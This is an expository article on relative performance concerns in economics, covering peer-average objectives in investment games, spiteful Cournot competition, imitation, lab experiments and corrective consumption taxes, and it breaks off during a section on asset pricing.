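# Relative performance concerns in games: how comparing one's payoff with the average of others changes equilibrium behaviour

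## What it means to judge a gain against the average of others

An agent, meaning any decision-maker such as an investor, a firm or a household, has relative performance concerns when it cares about both its own result and how that result compares with the results of others. If a fund manager earns 4% in a year when rival funds earn 8%, the manager's clients are 4% richer, but some of them may now prefer a rival. Frei and dos Reis (2011), in *A financial market with interacting investors*, ask whether a client should be satisfied with a manager who returned 4%. They answer that it depends mainly on the risk the manager took and on how the markets performed that year. Standard portfolio theory accounts for the risk but usually leaves out the comparison.

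The problem becomes a game when rival fund managers also compare their returns with the average. Each fund's return then affects the average that the other managers use for comparison, so no manager can work out the best portfolio without predicting what the others will hold.

### The basic objective

Write X for the agent's own result and X̄ for the peer average, the mean result with which the agent compares. The basic objective is a weighted sum of the agent's own result and the gap to the peers:

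(1 − λ)X + λ(X − X̄)

The comparison weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying out gives X − λX + λX − λX̄. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves

X − λX̄

Frei and dos Reis write the objective in both forms, as do Espinosa and Touzi (2010) in *Optimal investment under relative performance concerns*. The short form shows that a one-point rise in the peer average hurts the agent as much as losing λ points of their own gain.

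At λ = 0 the fund manager values the year at 4, whatever the rivals earned. At λ = 1/2 the value is 4 − 8/2 = 0, the same as a year in which nobody earned anything. At λ = 1 it is −4. Only the gap between the manager's return and the rivals' counts here, so earning 4% when the rivals earn 8% is as bad as losing 4% when they break even. *Mean Field Game of Optimal Relative Investment with Jump Risk* (2021) describes the two ends of the scale the same way, with ordinary utility from one's own wealth at 0 and no concern for absolute performance at 1.

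Authors differ on whether the average includes the agent's own result. With N agents, Espinosa and Touzi, like Frei and dos Reis, average the other N − 1 results. Du, Liang and Wu (2026), in *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance*, average all N. In small groups, this choice changes what a given λ means. With two agents and λ = 1/2, the inclusive average gives X₁ − (X₁ + X₂)/4, which equals ¾(X₁ − X₂/3), so a weight of 1/2 on the inclusive average is equivalent to a weight of 1/3 on the rival. With 100 agents, the same conversion turns 1/2 into about 0.497, and the difference hardly matters.

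In a second variation, DeMarzo and Kaniel (2021) divide the whole expression by 1 − λ in *Contracting in Peer Networks*, which studies workers who compare wages. Under the basic formula, a rise of one dollar for everybody adds only 1 − λ to each agent's objective. After the division it adds a full dollar, so a stronger taste for comparison does not by itself make a shared gain worth less. The division never changes which of two certain outcomes an agent prefers, but it matters under risk because it magnifies gains and losses alike before the agent weighs the risk.

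### Best response and Nash equilibrium

An agent's best response is the choice that maximises its objective, given everyone else's choices. Suppose the owners of two food carts each choose between a busy square, where the day's trade is worth $100, and a quiet street, where it is worth $60. If both pick the same spot, they split its trade equally. For an owner who cares only about income, the best response is the street if the rival is in the square, since $60 is more than half of $100, and the square if the rival is in the street.

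A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, in which each choice is a best response to the rest. One cart in the square and one in the street is such an equilibrium because neither owner would gain by moving alone.

If both owners have a comparison weight of 1/2, the owner in the street gets 60 − 100/2 = 10. Moving to the square would yield 50 − 50/2 = 25, so the owner moves, giving up $10 of income and costing the rival $50. Both owners end up in the square earning $50 each, and neither wants to leave. The same happens at any weight λ above 1/5, because 60 − 100λ is then less than 50 − 50λ.

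The cart owners can take customers from each other, but investors in a large market cannot. Frei and dos Reis make the usual assumption that their agents' trades do not move prices. Comparison instead affects the risks these investors take, so a model of them has to specify how they treat risk.

### Risk tolerance and two kinds of utility

Risk tolerance, written δ, is the inverse of risk aversion, so an agent with a larger δ takes more risk for a given reward. Under exponential utility, also known as CARA (constant absolute risk aversion), an agent values an amount x at −exp(−x/δ). Faced with a coin toss that wins or loses $1,000, such an agent would pay about $124 to avoid it if δ = $4,000, and about $240 if δ = $2,000. Neither figure depends on the agent's wealth.

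Under power utility, or CRRA (constant relative risk aversion), an agent values wealth x at x^(1−1/δ)/(1 − 1/δ), or at log x when δ = 1. Here δ has no units, and the amount an agent invests in risky assets depends on wealth. Suppose a stock returns 5% a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor with exponential utility and δ = $4,000 holds $5,000 of the stock, whether total wealth is $10,000 or $100,000. An investor with power utility and δ = 0.4 holds half of total wealth in the stock, which is $5,000 in the first case and $50,000 in the second.

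The formula δμ/σ², where μ is the average extra return and σ is the standard deviation, gives both answers, as an amount of money under exponential utility and a fraction of wealth under power utility. This holding is called the Merton portfolio, after the economist Robert Merton, and is optimal for an investor who does not compare results with others. An investor who does compare applies the same utility functions to a relative result. Under exponential utility, this investor maximizes the expected value of −exp(−(X − λX̄)/δ).

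### Subtracting the average or dividing by it

The objective X − λX̄ is an additive comparison. In a ratio comparison, agents value X/X̄^λ, their own result divided by the peer average raised to the power λ. This equals X^(1−λ) × (X/X̄)^λ, so it multiplies the weighted absolute and relative results, whereas the basic objective adds them. The fund manager's money grew by a factor of 1.04 while the rivals' grew by 1.08, so the ratio objective is 1.04 at λ = 0, almost exactly 1 at λ = 1/2 and 0.963 at λ = 1.

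Additive and ratio comparisons can disagree because the first depends on amounts of money and the second on rates of return. If a $1 billion fund grows by 4% while a $100 million fund grows by 8%, the larger fund's lead widens from $900 million to $932 million, so its manager gains ground on an additive comparison at λ = 1. The ratio of the larger fund to the smaller falls from 10 to 9.63, so the same manager loses ground on a ratio comparison.

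Daniel Lacker and Thaleia Zariphopoulou, in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria* (2017), combine additive comparison with exponential utility and ratio comparison with power utility. They fit together this way because exponential utility allows negative wealth, for which a ratio makes little sense, while power utility requires positive wealth. In the ratio case they use the geometric mean of the peers' wealth, which is the N-th root of the product of N wealth levels. Taking logarithms then turns the ratio objective into log X minus λ times the average of the peers' log wealth, which is an additive comparison of growth. *On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information* (2026) reports that every study of relative performance in very large populations links the agents through the mean of their peers' wealth or its geometric counterpart.

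### Four ideas that resemble it

A manager who earned 6% last year and feels let down by 4% this year is making a comparison with the past, which economists call "habit". Rivals' choices don't affect this comparison, so the manager solves a planning problem alone. In a mixed form called external habit, the standard is other people's past consumption. *Mean-field game of mean-variance portfolio optimization with peer-based risk aversion* (2026) notes that Bo, Wang and Yu treated external habit as a relative performance game in 2024.

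Clients may also judge a manager against a stock index that no single fund can move. The index replaces X̄ in the formula, but each manager can again find the best portfolio alone, because one fund's risk-taking doesn't change the target for the others. Under a peer average, a fund that takes more risk does change the others' target, so they adjust, and their adjustment changes the first fund's target in turn. The analysis therefore requires a Nash equilibrium only when the benchmark is a peer average.

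In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Relative performance games have this property only at λ = 1. If every agent has the same weight, the objectives add up to (1 − λ) times the total of all results, so below λ = 1 the agents still share an interest in a larger total. With λ = 1/2, standing in the square together is worth 25 to each cart owner, while taking turns there would be worth an average of 40 to each. With λ = 1, both arrangements are worth zero to them, so they have no reason to agree on anything. Even at λ = 1, only the money gaps add up to zero, and agents who dislike risk can all lose when those gaps become more random.

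The last related idea is a pay contract that rewards relative results. DeMarzo and Kaniel keep it strictly apart from a worker's own concern with relative pay, since a worker under such a contract may care only about their own pay. An employer who wants to reward effort and ignore luck can subtract a multiple of the colleagues' average output from a worker's output, because a recession or a boom affects them all. The best multiple depends on how closely their luck is correlated. In DeMarzo and Kaniel's model without any taste for comparison, it is 0.9 for a worker with nine colleagues when the correlation between any two workers' luck is 1/2.

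A taste for comparison pushes the contract the other way. A worker who minds earning less than colleagues also faces the risk that they have a good year and collect larger bonuses. The employer can insure the worker by paying more when colleagues do well, and if the taste is strong enough, this outweighs the subtraction for luck. A manager whose pay equals the fund's return minus half the rivals' return will act on X − X̄/2 without any feelings about the rivals, so an observer cannot tell from portfolio choices alone whether λ comes from the manager or from the contract.

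### From Veblen to portfolio games

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people accumulate wealth chiefly to rank well against those with whom they class themselves. He wrote that a person below the community's normal standard is chronically dissatisfied, and that one who reaches it strains to put "a wider and ever-widening pecuniary interval between himself and this average standard". He concluded that no general increase in wealth could satisfy this desire. The formula gives the same result at λ = 1, because adding the same amount to every fortune leaves X − X̄ unchanged. Veblen also allowed for other motives, such as comfort and security, which corresponds to a weight below 1. In the same chapter, he remarked that people soon get used to a new standard of wealth and stop enjoying it.

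The popular name for the idea, "keeping up with the Joneses", came from a newspaper comic strip. According to Grammarphobia's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2017), the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest citation for the phrase is the strip's title in the New York *Globe* of 1 April 1913. The strip's creator, Arthur Momand, drew on his neighbours in Cedarhurst, New York, where he and his wife had lived beyond their means as newlyweds. The Joneses never appear in the strip. A later story traces the phrase to the rich relatives of the novelist Edith Wharton, who was born a Jones, but Grammarphobia found no printed example of that story from her lifetime.

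In 1949, the Harvard economist James Duesenberry proposed a theory of saving based on how people compare themselves with others. *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics* (McCormick, 2018) describes the puzzle behind the theory. In household surveys from 1935–36 and 1941–42, Americans with higher incomes saved a larger share of them. Yet the share of national income saved did not tend to rise between 1869 and 1929, even as the country grew richer. Duesenberry's explanation, the relative income hypothesis, was that people spend more when they often see others with better goods. Poor households see such goods constantly and rich ones seldom, so the rich save a larger share of their income. When all incomes double, everybody's relative position stays the same, and so does the pressure to spend. Duesenberry added habit to explain why saving falls in recessions, since families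 whose income drops save less to maintain the way of life they are used to.

McCormick points out that Duesenberry and Veblen disagree about equality. Duesenberry thought that if everyone had the same income, the pressure to spend would fade and saving would eventually rise. Veblen expected people to keep trying to outdo one another. The objective X − λX̄ is closer to Veblen's view, because an agent who is already ahead of the average values gaining another dollar on it as much as an agent who is catching up. Milton Friedman's 1957 permanent income hypothesis, in which households spend according to their expected lifetime income, displaced Duesenberry's theory from the textbooks, although McCormick considers Duesenberry's theory better.

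Comparison returned through finance, where DeMarzo and Kaniel date its use in asset pricing theory to work by Andrew Abel in 1990. Espinosa and Touzi then sought to bring relative wealth into the theory of portfolio choice. They looked for Nash equilibria among N investors who each maximise the expected utility of X − λX̄. The journal version, *Optimal Investment Under Relative Performance Concerns* (Espinosa and Touzi, 2015), became the usual starting point for later authors. Lacker and Zariphopoulou extended the problem to a mean field game, the limit with very many agents, where each agent reacts to the distribution of the whole population but cannot change it alone. Du and colleagues (2026) still use the additive objective, for investors who also compare their consumption and know the returns and risks of their assets only to within a range.

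## When comparison changes the best choice

An agent can care how others do and still make the same choice it would make without the comparison. Suppose a fund manager picks between a bond portfolio that returns 3% on average and a stock portfolio that returns 5%, while rival funds return 8%. Without comparison, bonds score 3 and stocks score 5. With a comparison weight of λ = 1/2, the objective X − λX̄ scores bonds at 3 − 4 = −1 and stocks at 5 − 4 = 1. Stocks lead by two points in both cases because the comparison subtracts the same amount from both options.

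Comparison does not change the best choice of a risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the expected outcome, provided that choice does not affect the others' results. The same is true of some agents who dislike risk. When the peers' result X̄ is a known number, the exponential utility −exp(−(X − λX̄)/δ) equals −exp(−X/δ) times the constant exp(λX̄/δ). Multiplying by a positive constant does not change which portfolio is best, so an investor with this utility holds the Merton portfolio at any λ.

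In *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings*, Clark and Oswald (1998) conclude that caring about relative position is not enough by itself to make people imitate one another. Comparison changes an agent's best choice only if a higher peer average changes how much the agent values one more unit, or if the agent can match the risks its peers take or lower their results.

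### A higher average can make one more unit worth more

Suppose the agent gives up leisure to earn X, and leisure does not enter the comparison. How much it works then depends on what one more unit of X is worth. If the agent values its relative result at u(X − λX̄), one more unit is worth u′(X − λX̄). Differentiating again, this time with respect to the peer average, gives the cross-derivative:

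−λu″(X − λX̄)

Under diminishing returns u″ is negative, so the cross-derivative is positive for any λ above 0, and a richer peer group always gives this agent more reason to keep up. With logarithmic utility, λ = 1/2 and both the agent and its peers at 10, the agent's marginal utility is 1/(10 − 5) = 0.20. If the peers move up to 12, it rises to 1/(10 − 6) = 0.25, so the agent will give up more leisure for an extra unit.

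Clark and Oswald separate the comparison from the private benefit. Their agent maximises λv(X − X̄) + (1 − λ)u(X) − k(X), where v is the satisfaction from being ahead and k is the cost of reaching X. When the peer average rises by one unit, the agent's own choice moves by

λv″ / (λv″ + (1 − λ)u″ − k″)

The denominator is negative at any maximum, so the sign depends only on v″. If each further step ahead of the others adds less satisfaction than the last, v″ is negative and the agent does more when its peers do more. If each step adds the same amount, v″ is zero and the agent's choice doesn't depend on theirs. If each step adds more than the last, v″ is positive and the agent does less when they do more. For example, a musician who gains little from being slightly above average but a lot from being a star may practise less when the general standard rises, because stardom is now harder to reach.

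People in this model want to be different from one another, but those with diminishing returns to being ahead still imitate each other. A larger weight λ on comparison does not always make them imitate more closely. For example, Clark and Oswald show that when the private benefit and the cost are both linear, the agent matches its peers one for one at any λ above zero.

Ratio comparison is less predictable. Write γ for relative risk aversion, which is 1/δ, and take power utility of X/X̄^λ. One more unit of X is then worth X^(−γ) × X̄^(λ(γ−1)), and the cross-derivative is

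λ(γ − 1) × X^(−γ) × X̄^(λ(γ−1)−1)

A higher peer average makes one more unit worth more to the agent when γ > 1 and less when γ < 1. Suppose λ = 1/2 and the peer average doubles. At γ = 3, the value of one more unit doubles. At γ = 1 it does not change, and at γ = 1/2 it falls by 16%, so the agent makes less effort.

Harbaugh (1996), in *Falling Behind the Joneses*, explains the threshold by two opposing effects. When peers move ahead, an agent loses status and wants more urgently to regain it, which Harbaugh calls the deprivation effect. But the same gain in status now also takes more consumption. A Japanese consumer in 1990, for example, had to buy far more or far better goods than in 1950. This price effect lowers the value of one more unit of consumption. The deprivation effect is larger when γ exceeds 1, and the two cancel when γ equals 1. Harbaugh shows that Duesenberry's relative income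 hypothesis therefore needs γ above 1, a condition that most empirical estimates satisfy. The same threshold applies to consumers who compare their spending with their neighbours' and to investors who divide their own wealth by their peers' average.

### Matching the risks that peers take

Peers' results are usually uncertain, so a risk-averse agent can reduce the risk in its relative result by holding the same assets as its peers.

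Take two assets with the same average return and the same variance σ², whose returns are independent, and suppose all the peers hold asset A. An investor who makes no comparison and wants the least risk splits the money equally, which brings the variance down to σ²/2. An investor with weight λ who puts a share w into A and the rest into B has a relative result of (w − λ)A + (1 − w)B. Its variance is

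((w − λ)² + (1 − w)²)σ²

which is smallest at w = (1 + λ)/2. With λ = 1/2 the investor puts three quarters of the money into A, and at λ = 1 all of it. Asset A is no better than it was before. It has become safer for this investor, because when A does badly the peers do badly too.

With exponential utility and trades too small to move prices, an investor who subtracts the peers' average wealth from its own departs from the Merton portfolio only to match the peers' risk. This motive doesn't require the investor to expect any effect on its peers, and it doesn't depend on how much the investor needs one more dollar. The whole analysis of such investors is based on this motive.

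### Lowering a rival's profit

An agent that can affect the others' results has a reason to respond even if it is risk-neutral. The standard example is the model of competition that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Two firms make the same product and choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂, at the same time. Each unit costs c to make and sells at a price of a − Q, where Q is the total output. Each firm maximises its own profit minus λ times its rival's. Both earn the same margin per unit, so the objective of firm 1 is

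(q₁ − λq₂)(a − c − q₁ − q₂)

Setting the derivative with respect to q₁ to zero gives the best response:

q₁ = (a − c − (1 − λ)q₂)/2

In equilibrium the two firms make the same amount, q, so 2q = a − c − (1 − λ)q and

q = (a − c)/(3 − λ)

The table shows the results for a − c = 12. A weight of −1 means that firms value the rival's profit as much as their own.

| λ | Output per firm | Price minus unit cost | Profit per firm |
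|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary equilibrium at λ = 0, where both firms make 4 units, shows why output rises. If firm 1 makes a fifth unit, the margin falls from 4 to 3. Firm 1's profit drops from 16 to 15 and its rival's from 16 to 12. A firm that cares only about its own profit stays at 4. With λ = 1/2, the extra unit raises firm 1's objective from 16 − 8 = 8 to 15 − 6 = 9, so the firm expands.

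At λ = −1 the firms act together like a monopolist. They produce 6 units in total and can split them in any way. The table shows the even split. At λ = 1 firm 1's objective becomes q₁(12 − q₁) − q₂(12 − q₂). The rival's output appears only in a separate term, so firm 1 makes 6 units whatever the rival does. A monopolist would also make 6 units, but when both firms do so, the price falls to cost.

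The firms lose and their customers gain. For games in general, *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) proves that shifting weight from spite towards altruism never lowers the players' total payoff at stable equilibria, but can lower it at unstable ones.

With n firms, each subtracting λ times the average profit of the other n − 1, the same steps lead to

q = (a − c)/(n + 1 − λ)

The comparison still matters when there are many rivals. Each rival counts for only λ/(n − 1), but an extra unit of output lowers the profits of all n − 1 of them, so the two effects cancel. With ten firms and a − c = 12, raising λ from 0 to 1/2 cuts the margin from 1.09 to 0.57. At λ = 1 the price equals the unit cost with any number of firms.

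### Survival and imitation

Firms may behave as if λ were 1 without any wish to beat their rivals. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that when firms have market power, competition may not weed out those that fail to maximise profit, contrary to Milton Friedman's argument. A firm that gives up some profit reduces its own chance of survival, but if its action costs its competitors even more, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

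In the example with two firms, suppose one moves from 4 units to 6 while the other stays at 4. The margin falls to 2, so the larger firm earns 12 and the smaller one 8. Both earn less than before, but the firm that stayed at its profit-maximising output has lost more. A firm cannot earn more than a rival that makes 6 units. If it makes q units, the rival is ahead by 6(6 − q) − q(6 − q) = (6 − q)², which is never negative.

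This reasoning depends on a small population. A firm's own profit does not count among its competitors' profits, so harming them improves its relative standing, but in an infinite population harming one player does not change the average. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer finds spiteful behaviour in finite populations and recovers the usual theory of evolutionary stability as a limiting case. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011) note in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, with two players, a strategy is stable in Schaffer's sense exactly when both players choosing it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each maximises their own payoff minus the other's, which is the additive comparison at λ = 1.

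Imitation leads to the same outcome. Vega-Redondo (1996) studied firms that copy whichever firm did best and occasionally try something else. In the long run, they all produce the Walrasian output, the amount a firm would choose if it took the market price as given. If unit costs are constant and equal across firms, price equals unit cost.

In the two-firm example, copying the higher earner can raise output until neither firm makes a profit. Suppose one firm makes 5 units and the other makes 4. They earn 15 and 12, so the smaller firm copies the larger, and both then earn 10. If one of them tries 6 units, it earns 6 and the other earns 5, so the other copies it and both earn nothing. If one firm then tried 7 units, it would lose 7 while the other lost 6, so the other would not copy it. Imitators lose profit because they ignore the effect of their own output on the price.

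*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other games, including the use of a shared resource and contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize. Whether firms have equal costs matters to the theory. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) proves that with the slightest difference in costs, imitators spend some of their time at every outcome in which all firms choose the same output.

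### When a relative objective earns more money

Two firms that both have λ = 1 earn nothing, but one such firm facing an ordinary profit maximiser earns more than it would by maximising profit itself. It produces 6 units whatever its rival does. The rival's best response is 3 units, so the margin is 3 and the profits are 18 and 9. If both firms had λ = 0, each would earn 16. The firm with λ = 1, which cares only about the gap between the two profits, earns more because its rival expects a high output and produces less.

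Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, ask how general this is. Some of their players maximise their own payoff, while others also value its ratio to the average payoff. The players who compare earn more than the others in two large classes of games. In the first class, players do less of an action when others do more of it, as firms do with output. This result requires that each player's action helps or harms the others and that the original game has no asymmetric equilibrium. In the second class, players do more when others do more, as firms typically do with prices. There, a single player who compares earns more than all the others whenever it acts differently from them in equilibrium.

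A player who compares payoffs can end up ahead of the others and still earn less than it would have without comparing. Suppose two firms with no costs sell different products, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. With λ = 0 on both sides, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one firm switches to λ = 1, it charges 3 and the other responds with 3.75. The firm that compares then earns 29.25, which is more than its rival's 28.13 but 2.75 less than before. Its low price leads the rival to lower its price too, whereas when firms compete on output, a high output leads the rival to produce less.

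The advantage can disappear when the original game has lopsided equilibria. Koçkesen and colleagues give the example of two players who can each yield or fight. If both yield, they get 10 each, and if both fight, they get 1 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 15 and the other player 5. With an additive comparison, a player who faces a determined fighter gets 5 − 15λ from yielding and 1 − λ from fighting back. If λ is below 2/7, this player still yields and ends up 10 behind. *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games* (Hehenkamp, 2006) found that players who compare can also come out ahead in games outside the two classes.

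An owner can use the advantage deliberately by paying a manager for relative profit. In the output game of Koçkesen and colleagues, an owner who faces a profit-maximising rival always does so. With a − c = 12, the best weight λ to write into the contract is 1, which gives the owner a profit of 18. If both owners can write such contracts, each chooses λ = 1/3. Both firms then make 4.5 units and earn 13.5, less than the 16 each would earn if neither used such a contract. The rival must also know the contract, because a secret change would not make the rival cut output. Koçkesen and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this objection aside.

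### What happened in the laboratory

*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997) tested whether people compete harder when they can see their rivals' profits. The experiment put 120 people at Humboldt University in Berlin into markets of four firms. The price was 100 minus total output, and the unit cost was 1. Each market ran for 40 periods, and in every period after the first, each firm had a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change its output. Subjects were paid according to their own profit and got nothing extra for beating the others.

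In this market, four firms acting together as a monopolist would produce 49.5 units in total. They would produce 79.2 in the ordinary Cournot equilibrium and 99 if price equalled cost. Huck and colleagues varied what the subjects knew and ran six markets for each version.

| Knowledge of demand and cost | Information about rivals | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Total output only | 82.6 |
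| Complete | Each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| General description | Each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| None | None | 93.6 |
| None | Each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |

Among subjects who knew the market, seeing each rival's output and profit raised total output by about nine units, close to half the distance from the Cournot equilibrium to the competitive outcome. Subjects who had only a general description of the market came closest to the competitive outcome, although Huck and colleagues left out one of the six groups, in which a single subject kept flooding the market. The figure of 138.9 is harder to interpret because those subjects lost money in almost every period, and the experimenters suspected that they had not understood the situation. Subjects did not collude in any market.

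Of the 24 subjects with full information about both the market and their rivals, 16 moved at least partly towards the best response, and only 6 clearly tended to copy the most profitable firm. A minority of imitators may therefore account for the extra output.

High output can come from confusion or imitation as well as from a wish to win, so the experiment does not measure a taste for comparison. Putting the outputs into the formula (a − c)/(n + 1 − λ) would give a weight of about 0.2 for subjects who knew the market but saw only their rivals' total, and about 0.7 for those who saw everything. But it would also give almost 0.8 for subjects who saw nothing of their rivals and so had no one to compare themselves with.

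Later experiments give firmer support to the finding that information about rivals increases competition than to the idea that imitation explains it. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, again found stronger competition when firms saw each rival's actions and profits and not just averages. This runs against a common worry among competition authorities that firms collude more easily when they can watch one another. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) found their subjects rather reluctant to imitate. Apesteguia and colleagues ran markets with unequal costs and found that the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well, even though their own theory no longer singles it out in that setting.

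Firms in small markets can move from competition to collusion over time. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran markets of two and three firms for 1,200 periods. Prices approached cost within the first 50 periods, as in earlier experiments, but the firms then gradually cut output towards the collusive level. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment with four firms and found that competition lasted for all 1,200 periods. Results from 40 periods may therefore be a reasonable guide to long-run behaviour with four firms but a poor one with two.

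A more direct test gives subjects a reason to care about the gap between their payoffs and then removes it. In *Competitiveness and Spiteful Behavior*, two firms chose outputs over two periods, and a firm that earned more than its rival in the first period had lower costs in the second. Subjects competed very hard in the first period and moved to Cournot play in the second, when being ahead was no longer rewarded. When one firm chose before the other, Cournot play was the most common result, which may mean that second movers punished leaders who tried to take a larger share.

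## Consumers who keep up with their neighbours

When a household buys a bigger car, its neighbours may enjoy their own cars less, even though the price of those cars has not changed. Economists call this a consumption externality: one household's spending affects another's well-being directly rather than through prices. A Cournot firm, by contrast, hurts its rival by driving down the price at which both sell.

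### Jealousy, keeping up and catching up

A household whose neighbours buy bigger cars may feel worse off, and it may also decide to work longer and buy a bigger car itself. Either reaction can occur without the other, and Bill Dupor and Wen-Fang Liu gave them separate names in *Jealousy and Equilibrium Overconsumption* (2003). According to *Choosing to keep up with the Joneses* (Barnett, Bhattacharya and Bunzel, 2008), Dupor and Liu call it jealousy when a rise in average consumption lowers a household's utility, and keeping up with the Joneses when the rise makes the household value its own consumption more relative to leisure. The second definition is the cross-derivative test applied to the choice between consumption and leisure.

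A household that enjoys its neighbours' good fortune feels admiration, the opposite of jealousy. The opposite of keeping up with the Joneses is "running away from the Joneses", which means wanting less of a good because others have more of it. Harriger, Khanna and Pape (2010), in *Conspicuous Consumption and Inequality*, give the example of a person who sees others wearing a new style and refuses to wear it.

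Catching up with the Joneses differs from keeping up with them in timing. A household that catches up compares its consumption today with what others consumed in the past, so its neighbours' spending this year affects it only from next year on.

### An example with work and consumption

Take a large number of identical households. Each works h thousand hours a year, earns w per thousand hours and spends everything it earns, so its consumption is c = wh. Its utility is

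ln(c − λc̄) − h

where c̄ is average consumption, which no household can change alone. An extra dollar of consumption is worth 1/(c − λc̄) to the household and costs 1/w in extra work. Setting the two equal gives the best response:

c = w + λc̄

Since all households are alike, c equals c̄ in equilibrium, and each household chooses c = w/(1 − λ).

A planner who chooses for everyone knows that the average rises with each household's consumption. The planner therefore sets c̄ = c before maximising ln((1 − λ)c) − c/w, which gives c = w for any λ. The table shows the results for a wage of $20 an hour.

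| λ | Hours households choose | Consumption households choose | Planner's hours | Planner's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $20,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | $25,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | $40,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 |

Suppose λ = 0.5 and everyone starts at the planner's choice of $20,000. A single household then does best by consuming 20,000 + 10,000 = $30,000. Once all households do so, the best response rises to $35,000, then to $37,500, and settles at $40,000. Each household now works 2,000 hours instead of 1,000, and is as badly off as if everyone had kept working 1,000 hours but lost 26% of their consumption. At λ = 0.2 the equivalent loss is only 2.6%.

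An earnings tax can correct this. If the government takes a share τ of earnings and returns the revenue in equal lump sums, an extra thousand hours of work earn a household only (1 − τ)w, and its refund doesn't depend on its own hours. Its best response becomes c = (1 − τ)w + λc̄, so equilibrium consumption is (1 − τ)w/(1 − λ). Setting τ = λ brings consumption back to w. At λ = 0.5, each household earns $20,000, pays $10,000 in tax and gets $10,000 back. At λ = 0.2, the tax and the refund are each $4,000. With this tax, a household keeps 1 − λ of each extra dollar it earns, which is how much c − λc̄ rises when every household consumes an extra dollar.

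The example is a special case of a model by Ljungqvist and Uhlig (2000) in *Tax Policy and Aggregate Demand Management Under Catching Up with the Joneses*. They replace the logarithm with (c − λc̄)^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where γ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, and find that the best tax rate is still λ, whatever the wage. When γ is smaller than λ, a higher wage makes every household in their untaxed economy worse off, because households work so much more in response. Similarly, Langtry (2023) finds in *Keeping Up with "The Joneses"* that raising the cost of consumption can increase welfare. In that model, a few people starting to compare more strongly is also enough to raise consumption and lower welfare for everyone.

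The households in the example are both jealous and keen to keep up, but only the jealousy makes them work too much. Suppose their utility were ln c − ½ ln c̄ − h. An extra dollar of consumption would then be worth 1/c whatever the neighbours did, so households would not imitate one another, and each would work 1,000 hours. A planner would still choose 500 hours, because when one household consumes more, the others together lose half as much utility as it gains. Households can also keep up with one another and buy too little. This happens when other people's purchases raise both a household's utility and its wish to buy, as they can with telephones, which are more useful when others have them.

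### Taxes over the business cycle

When households keep up with their neighbours, the best tax rate is the same in a boom as in a recession. Ljungqvist and Uhlig show that it should vary when households instead catch up, which means they compare their consumption with a standard based on last year's average. If the standard is λ times that average, this year's spending harms others only next year, so the planner discounts the harm. In an economy without shocks, the best rate is then βλ, where β is the weight households put on next year's utility relative to this year's. With β = 0.97, the rate is 19.4% at λ = 0.2 and 48.5% at λ = 0.5.

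The tax rate should rise in booms. When productivity is temporarily high, households consume a lot and so raise the standard for the following years, when they will produce less. A tax increase restrains them, while a tax cut in a recession keeps consumption up. Ljungqvist and Uhlig point out that Keynesian economists give the same advice, but for a different reason. If the boom is likely to last, the tax increase should be smaller, since people will be able to afford the higher standard for longer.

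The adjustments are tiny. If nine tenths of a productivity shock carries over from one year to the next and λ = 0.5, their formula implies that a 1% rise in productivity should raise the tax rate from 48.50% to about 48.54%. In their simulations, adjusting the tax over the cycle also adds little to welfare. With λ = 0.5, γ = 1.5 and small shocks, a household in an economy with no tax loses the equivalent of 7.8% of its consumption, compared with the planner's choice in an economy without shocks. A constant tax reduces this loss to 0.014%, and a tax that follows the cycle perfectly reduces it to 0.013%. At γ = 5, the loss without a tax falls to about 2%.

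The model has no capital, so its households as a group cannot save for bad years. *Can Taxes Stabilize the Economy in the Presence of Consumption Externalities?* includes taxes on capital income and gives another reason to raise rates in booms. When households face financing constraints, keeping up with the neighbours can lead to booms and slumps driven only by people's beliefs, and taxes that rise enough in booms prevent them. The taxes have to vary more when households compare themselves more strongly with others.

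### Comparison and the price of risk

Economists who study asset prices began using people's comparisons of their own consumption with others' to explain the equity premium puzzle, which Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described in 1985. Between 1889 and 1978, American stocks returned about 7% a year after inflation, while safe short-term bills returned less than 1%. Total consumption varied so little from year to year that stocks should not have seemed very risky. Raising risk aversion γ in the standard model widens the predicted gap between these returns, but it also raises the predicted interest rate. People with a high γ dislike uneven consumption, so in a growing economy they want to borrow against their higher future income.

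Andrew Abel's *Asset Prices under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses* (1990) uses a ratio comparison with last year's average:

(c_t / c̄_{t−1}^λ)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

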